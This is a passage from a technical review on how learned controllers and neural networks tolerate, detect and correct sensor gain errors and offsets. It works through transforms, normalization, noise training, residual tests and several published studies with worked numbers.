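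The proof requires a starting controller that is mean-square stable, since the cost is infinite otherwise. The initial states must also vary in every direction. In the scalar example with σ = 0.5, the algorithm could start anywhere between k = 0.54 and k = 1.86. A starting value of 2 would be acceptable only without noise.

The result also holds, with high probability, if the algorithm estimates the gradient from trial runs instead of a known model. With gain noise, the algorithm has to take smaller steps and needs more and longer trial runs than it would without noise. The proof also assumes that the noise stays within a limited range.

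These guarantees cover linear controllers that observe the true state, with noise in the system's dynamics and in the effect of the controller's actions. They don't cover neural networks or gain noise in the sensor.

### Controllers learned from recorded data

Engineers can also calculate a controller directly from recorded measurements, without first building a model. In *Fragility Analysis of Data-Driven Feedback Gains*, Li, Shakouri and Camlibel (2025) studied how much the gains of such a controller can change before stability is no longer guaranteed. One of their examples has two state variables and one control input. With a known model, they found a controller that remained stable for any change to its gains of up to 0.667, measured as the length of the vector of changes. With only four steps of noisy data, the largest change they could guarantee was 0.087, because the controller had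 to work for every system that could have produced the data.

The paper calls these changes additive because they add a matrix Δ to the controller's matrix K. But the resulting error in the control action is Δx, which grows with the state, as a signal-dependent sensor error would. A fixed gain error ε_i in each channel changes K by K diag(ε), and the length of this change is at most the length of K times the largest |ε_i|. Dividing each tolerance by the length of its controller's matrix therefore gives a gain error that the controller is guaranteed to tolerate. This is 45% with the known model and 3.8% with the noisy data.

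This conversion works for a finished controller, but designing one for the largest relative tolerance is a different problem, because the same percentage error causes larger changes in a controller with larger numbers. Li and colleagues call this the main difficulty with multiplicative perturbations, which they leave for future work along with cases where additive and multiplicative perturbations occur together.

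They also simulated a fighter aircraft with six state variables, using 1,000 random data sets of 30 steps for each noise level. The average tolerance was 2.98 with noise-free data and fell steadily toward zero as the noise increased. Noise during data collection can therefore leave the controller able to tolerate only a small sensor fault later, even if the fault is unrelated to that noise.

In *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation*, Wafi (2026) trained a neural network to control a simulated drone's yaw, the direction it points. The network received the yaw angle, its difference from the target angle and the accumulated difference. Wafi trained it without faults, and a separate algorithm then estimated sensor faults and subtracted them from the readings.

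Wafi models each sensor fault as an added term that changes by no more than a fixed amount per step. This suits a slowly drifting offset. A 10% gain error in the yaw reading fits less well, because the added term is then a tenth of the yaw angle. It rises from 0° to 9° as the drone turns through 90°, even though the gain stays constant. The bound on the estimation error therefore depends on how fast the drone turns. To apply this bound, an engineer would first have to prove that the drone's motion stays bounded under the fault, which is part of what the controller is supposed to ensure.

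## How can a learned system tolerate or detect signal-dependent faults?

Engineers can reduce the effect of a gain error by transforming the readings before they reach the network, or by training the network on faulty data. They can also try to detect the fault and correct the reading. Each method leaves some errors in place, and some make other errors worse.

### Logarithms and square roots

Taking the logarithm of a signal turns a gain error into an offset of the same size at every signal level, so methods that assume additive errors apply. In a 32 × 32 color image with no zero values, a common gain error of 10% changes the logarithms by a vector of length 5.3, however bright the image is, so a single error radius can cover it. Subtracting the average logarithm from every channel removes a common gain completely.

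Taking the logarithm of a sensor reading magnifies additive noise when the reading is near zero. The noise can also make such a reading negative, in which case its logarithm is undefined.

For a sensor with both additive and multiplicative noise, the inverse hyperbolic sine works better:

arsinh(x/c) = ln(x/c + √(x²/c² + 1)).

It is nearly proportional to x well below c and behaves like a logarithm well above it. The best c is the additive error divided by the relative error. For a sensor with an additive error of 0.1 and a relative error of 10%, c is 1. The noise at x is then 0.1√(x² + 1) and the slope of the function is 1/√(x² + 1), so the transformed noise is about 0.1 everywhere. The table shows how far two fixed faults shift the transformed reading.

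| True value | Gain error of 10%, logarithm | Gain error of 10%, arsinh | Offset of 0.1, logarithm | Offset of 0.1, arsinh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.069 | 0.095 | 0.069 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.69 | 0.099 |

With arsinh, neither fault causes a shift above 0.1. But a common gain no longer shifts every channel equally, so subtracting the average doesn't remove it exactly.

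The square root and its refinement, the Anscombe transformation, even out photon noise across signal levels but leave gain errors multiplicative. A gain of 1.1 becomes √1.1, or about 1.05. At 100 electrons, this raises 2√x, where x is the electron count, from 20 to 21, about one standard deviation of the photon noise. At 10,000 electrons, it raises 2√x from 200 to almost 210, about ten standard deviations. Bright pixels therefore need a separate gain correction.

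The square root also introduces a small bias, because the average of the square roots of several values is lower than the square root of the values' average. If a network averages the transformed values of many pixels and squares the result, the estimate is about 0.25 electrons too low. This error is 2.5% of a 10-electron signal and negligible in a bright image.

### Dividing out a common gain

Dividing every reading by the sum of all readings cancels a common gain exactly. A common gain also doesn't change the decision of a ReLU network without biases. Neither method corrects gain errors that differ between channels, and the division can spread a fault from one channel to the others. The table shows this for true readings of 10, 1 and 0.1.

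| State of channel 1 | Channel 1 after division | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.901 | 0.090 | 0.0090 |
| 10% too high | 0.909 | 0.083 | 0.0083 |
| Reads zero | 0 | 0.909 | 0.091 |

A 10% gain error in channel 1 shrinks to 0.9%, but the two healthy channels appear 8% too low. If channel 1 fails completely, the healthy channels appear ten times too high. With many channels, dividing by the median limits this distortion because one faulty channel barely moves the median.

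The division also discards the overall level of the signal, which a network needs in order to estimate total weight or brightness. When the inputs are weak, their sum is small, and dividing by it magnifies any additive noise, as in a fading radio link.

An engineer can instead normalize each channel over time by subtracting the mean of a recent window and dividing by the window's standard deviation. This removes a constant offset and a constant positive gain from each channel separately, but it also removes the channel's absolute level. A fault that begins partway through the window also distorts the normalized values of earlier, correct readings. Suppose a signal alternates between 9 and 11, which normalize to −1 and 1. If the gain rises to 1.1 halfway through the window, the window's mean becomes 10.5 and its standard deviation 1.16. A reading of 11 from before the fault then normalizes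 to 0.43 instead of 1.

### What training with noise penalizes

Training on noisy inputs makes a network less sensitive to that noise. To see which sensitivities it reduces, let f(x) be the network's output, y the correct answer and (f(x) − y)² the loss. Small additive noise δ changes the output by approximately Σδ_i ∂f/∂x_i. If the errors are independent with mean zero and variance σ², the average loss becomes

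(f(x) − y)² + σ² Σ(∂f/∂x_i)².

The cross terms average to zero, so the noise adds a penalty on the squared derivatives. A full second-order expansion contains one more term, σ²(f(x) − y)Σ∂²f/∂x_i². This term averages to zero if f(x) equals the mean correct answer for the input x, as it does for the function that minimizes the squared loss. Bishop showed in 1995 that training with small noise is equivalent to Tikhonov regularization, the general name for a penalty of this kind.

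For multiplicative noise, δ_i = x_iε_i, and the penalty becomes

σ² Σx_i²(∂f/∂x_i)².

If all channels share one random gain, the changes they cause in the output add before squaring, and the penalty is σ²(Σx_i ∂f/∂x_i)². Dropout on the inputs is also multiplicative noise, so it penalizes the same products of reading and derivative. The formula is exact only for a linear model, however, because dropout noise isn't small.

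The three-channel example from the Jacobian calculation has readings of 10, 1 and 0.1 and derivatives of 0.2, −1 and −5. With σ = 0.1, additive noise gives a penalty of 0.26, and the third channel accounts for 96% of it. Separate gain noise on each channel gives a penalty of 0.053, and the first channel accounts for 76% of it. Gain noise shared by all three gives 0.0025 because the channels' effects nearly cancel. Training with shared gain noise therefore does little to reduce sensitivity to separate gain errors.

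The best weights for a linear estimator depend on the noise model. For example, two sensors might measure the same quantity q, with the first reporting 10q and the second reporting q. An estimator that multiplies the readings by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results is correct on clean data whenever 10w₁ + w₂ = 1. Among the correct estimators, the one with the smallest w₁² + w₂² works best under weak additive noise, while the one with the smallest (10w₁)² + w₂² works best under weak gain noise. The table gives the standard deviation of the error under each kind of noise at q = 1, and the error if the first sensor reads zero.

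| Training noise | Weights | Additive noise of 0.1 | Separate gain noise of 10% | First sensor lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.099 and 0.0099 | 0.010 | 0.099 | −0.99 |
| Multiplicative | 0.05 and 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.071 | −0.50 |

Additive training makes the estimator rely almost entirely on the first sensor, because an offset of 0.1 matters less on a scale ten times as large. The estimator is then five times as accurate under additive noise, but it nearly fails when the first sensor fails. Gain training makes it rely on the sensors equally.

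As with gain smoothing, the engineer should apply the random gains to the raw readings, before standardization.

In *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*, Duddu, Pillai and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to tell two rings of points apart, with either additive or multiplicative noise on its inputs. Without noise, it classified 75.7% of the test points correctly. Weak noise of either kind raised this to 77.1%, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowered it to 44.3% in the additive case and 48.6% in the multiplicative case. These percentages all fit a test set of 70 points, so the improvement is probably one more point classified correctly. The comparison doesn't show whether training with either kind of noise protects against faulty inputs, because the researchers measured only the gap between training and test accuracy.

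Another of their experiments shows more clearly that protection against one disturbance may not carry over to another. They trained one network against worst-case additive changes to its inputs and another with Tikhonov regularization, then set some of each network's parameters to zero. As the share of zeroed parameters rose from 50% to 90%, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points in the network trained against input changes and by only 1 point in the regularized network.

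Training can also simulate complete sensor failures. In *Building robust prediction models for defective sensor data using Artificial Neural Networks*, Shekar, Rebelo de Sá and colleagues (2018) trained networks to judge the condition of vehicles' fuel systems from 149 signals. During training, they set between 20 and 140 of these inputs to zero or replaced them with random numbers. When they used random numbers, they chose the inputs afresh for each training example, because a network would learn to ignore inputs that were always noisy.

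This method encourages a network to use redundant sensors, as gain noise does in the two-sensor example. But a reading that is 10% too high still contains signal and the replaced inputs do not, so learning to work without a sensor is different from learning to correct its gain.

### Telling a gain fault from an offset

To detect a fault, a system needs an independent estimate x̂ of the true value, which a network can calculate from other sensors. The difference between the reading and this estimate is the residual. If the sensor has an offset b, a gain error ε and noise n, and the estimate is accurate, the residual is

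r = b + εx + n.

The offset adds the same error at every signal level, but the gain error adds none when the signal is zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a 10% gain error shifts a single reading by more than three standard deviations only when x is above 15.

Fitting a straight line to the residuals, with the estimate x̂ on the horizontal axis, separates the two faults. The slope of the line is the gain error and its value at zero is the offset. For N readings with noise of standard deviation s, and a signal with mean μ and standard deviation σ_x, the standard errors are

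s/(σ_x√N) for the gain error, and

(s/√N)√(1 + μ²/σ_x²) for the offset.

With 100 readings, s = 0.5, a mean signal of 10 and a signal standard deviation of 5, the gain error is uncertain by 1 percentage point and the offset by 0.11. If the signal standard deviation is only 0.1, these uncertainties rise to 50 percentage points and 5. The combined error at x = 10 is still uncertain by only 0.05, so the system can detect that the sensor is wrong but can't tell whether the gain or the offset is at fault. A feedback controller that holds a quantity close to its target creates this situation, and an engineer may have to vary the target to identify the fault.

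Using the reading instead of the estimate on the horizontal axis makes a healthy sensor appear to have a gain error, because the sensor's noise then appears on both axes. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and a signal standard deviation of 1, the fitted slope would be 0.2, which suggests a gain error of 20%. The estimate avoids this problem if its errors are unrelated to its size, as they should be for a network that minimizes squared error on healthy data.

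This test can miss a gain error shared by all sensors. If every sensor reads 10% too high, a network without biases also estimates a value 10% too high, so the residual stays close to zero. Detecting the fault requires a known input or a sensor whose gain is independent of the others.

Without an estimate from other sensors, a system can compare a channel's recent mean and standard deviation with their usual values. Adams, DeCollo and colleagues show in *The Impact of Sensor Faults on Condition Monitoring of a Hydraulic Actuator* that an offset shifts the mean but not the variance, while independent noise raises the variance but not the mean. A gain error multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation. The example in the table assumes that the true signal behaves as before.

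| Fault | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 |
| Offset of 1 | 11 | 2 |
| Added noise with a standard deviation of 0.92 | 10 | 2.2 |
| Gain error of 10% | 11 | 2.2 |

This comparison fails for a signal with a mean of zero, such as vibration, because a gain error and added noise then both change only the standard deviation. Correlation with a second sensor can distinguish the two faults, because a gain error leaves it unchanged, while the added noise in this example lowers it from 1 to 0.91.

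Adams and colleagues tested how sensor faults affect classifiers that judge the condition of a hydraulic system from 17 sensors. They put the faults in the training data and kept the test data clean. Offsets had no effect on classifiers that used only variances. Noise harmed classifiers that used variances when very few sensors were faulty, but harmed those that used only means once more than ten were faulty.

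They did not test gain errors, which would change both features. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean would stay at 0.2 under the gain error in the table, but an offset would change it. Choosing features for robustness can also reduce accuracy. With clean data, a decision tree identified the condition of the hydraulic accumulator in 93% of cases from the means and in only 81% from the variances.

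### A system that detects and corrects faults

A detector has to respond strongly to faults and a corrector has to suppress them, so Altinses and Schwung give these tasks to different parts of their system. An encoder compresses a camera image and a robot's motion signals into a list of numbers, the code, and a decoder reconstructs the image and signals from it. The researchers trained both only on clean data, because an encoder that learned to remove faults would hide them from the detector. They then froze the encoder and decoder and trained a detector and a corrector to work on the code. In the proposed industrial version, data that the detector classifies as clean skip the corrector.

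Training uses two opposing goals. One requires the codes of clean and faulty data to differ by at least a margin m, set at 0.5, and the other rewards the corrector for bringing them together. An input error δ can change the code by at most L‖δ‖, where L is the encoder's Lipschitz constant, so reaching the margin requires

L ≥ m/‖δ‖.

For a gain error, ‖δ‖ shrinks as the signal weakens. A 10% error in every channel requires L to be at least 0.5 if the signal has length 10, but at least 50 if it has length 0.1. Therefore, no fixed sensitivity is enough for gain errors in arbitrarily weak signals.

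Altinses and Schwung report a Lipschitz constant above 2 for the detector and about 0.01 for the corrector. The second value is hard to reconcile with successful correction. A function with this constant shrinks every difference at least a hundredfold, including the differences between healthy robot positions, which the decoder needs. The value can't describe the whole corrector unless the faulty codes are about a hundred times as spread out as the clean ones. Altinses and Schwung also use gradient clipping to limit the corrector's sensitivity, but clipping limits the size of each training step and doesn't bound how strongly the trained network responds to its inputs.

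The experiments used three datasets, one from the robot simulator MuJoCo and two from welding stations, one with a single robot and the other with two. *Performance benchmarking of multimodal data-driven approaches in industrial settings*, which introduced the datasets, describes them as synthetic. The table compares the system with the best of six other methods, including autoencoders and generative adversarial networks. It gives the combined reconstruction error for the camera and motion signals in hundredths, with the spread across repeated runs.

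| Test data | Altinses and Schwung | Best other method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 0.523 ± 0.042 | 0.835 ± 0.019 | 37% |
| One welding robot | 0.575 ± 0.088 | 0.673 ± 0.478 | 15% |
| Two welding robots | 0.855 ± 0.152 | 0.945 ± 0.143 | 10% |

The improvement was clear only for MuJoCo. With two robots, the difference was smaller than the spread of either method, and the system's camera error was about four times that of the best alternative. Removing the sensitivity controls raised the MuJoCo error to 0.645, still below that of the best alternative, so about 60% of the improvement there came from other parts of the design.

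The detector found 84% of the motion-sensor faults and 86% of the camera faults, and more than 99% of its fault reports were correct. It classified almost all missed faults as clean. In the industrial version, these faults would skip the corrector, so the system would leave about one fault in seven uncorrected. Giving more weight to detection during training raised detection accuracy to 98% but made the corrections worse, while giving more weight to correction lowered detection accuracy to 84.5%.

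Altinses and Schwung analyze multiplicative errors in their theory, but they do not name gain faults among those they injected or report results by fault type. They mention occlusion and mechanical wear, and they always left either the camera or the motion signals clean. The experiments therefore do not show how well the system handles gain errors, or a fault that affects both sources at once.

### Pretraining on simulated faults

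A network can also learn to tolerate faults before it learns its final task. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2025), in *From Faults to Features*, tested this by estimating a racing car's sideways speed from 11 other signals. Each input covered one second, or 20 readings per signal. They replaced stretches of these signals with the signal's mean, added an offset of up to three standard deviations, or added random noise. They trained an encoder to restore the original values, which it could do only by using the other signals, because a corrupted stretch lasted the whole second on average. They then froze the encoder and trained a small network to estimate the speed from its output.

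The test included a fault absent from pretraining, the doubling of one signal at a time. The pretrained network made smaller errors under this fault than the same network without pretraining. Networks pretrained without offsets gave more variable results under both offsets and gain errors, so offsets were an important part of the method. Brandt and colleagues assume that an offset can substitute for a gain error over a short period. This is plausible if the signal hardly changes within one second, because doubling it then adds an almost constant amount. The protection could be weaker for fast signals or longer inputs, for which Brandt and colleagues suggest adding more types of fault.

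Pretraining on one type of fault can reduce robustness to another. A network pretrained only on mean replacement was the most robust to that fault, but on a track absent from its training data, it was less robust to offsets than the network without pretraining.

The researchers also used the method in a modified Lexus LC 500 that drove itself around a test circuit. The network estimated the car's sideslip angle, the angle between the direction it points and the direction it moves, and the controller used this estimate to steer. When the team corrupted the wheel-speed signals by adding noise or an offset, or by replacing them with their mean, the pretrained network kept the car stable. With the ordinary network, the safety driver had to intervene within seconds on the first attempt, and the car crossed the virtual track limits on the second. Faults in the forward-speed signal made the car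 unstable even with the pretrained network.

*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) later compared six types of model on nine datasets, including air quality, heart rate and battery charge, with ten kinds of sensor fault. Every model did worse than always guessing the training mean under at least one fault setting. The researchers also trained a transformer, the type of network used in the car study, with the earlier pretraining method, random removal of whole sensors and worst-case input changes. These methods closed the gap between the transformer and the most robust models, but each reduced its accuracy on clean data. In the car study, pretraining had improved clean accuracy on the familiar track and left it about the same on the new one, so the car study's result doesn't hold in general.

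The benchmark's gain faults multiply a signal by a constant of up to 3 after standardization. A reading equal to the training mean therefore stays correct, and the strongest gain fault causes a typical error of 2 standard deviations, compared with 3 for the strongest offset. All the gains are above 1, so the test excludes weakened sensors, such as those with the scale factors of 0.3 to 0.7 that Balaban and colleagues collected. It also omits the offset that a gain error in the raw reading produces after standardization. For a channel whose mean is far from zero, like the thermometer in kelvin, the benchmark's offset test resembles a real gain fault more closely than its scaling test does.
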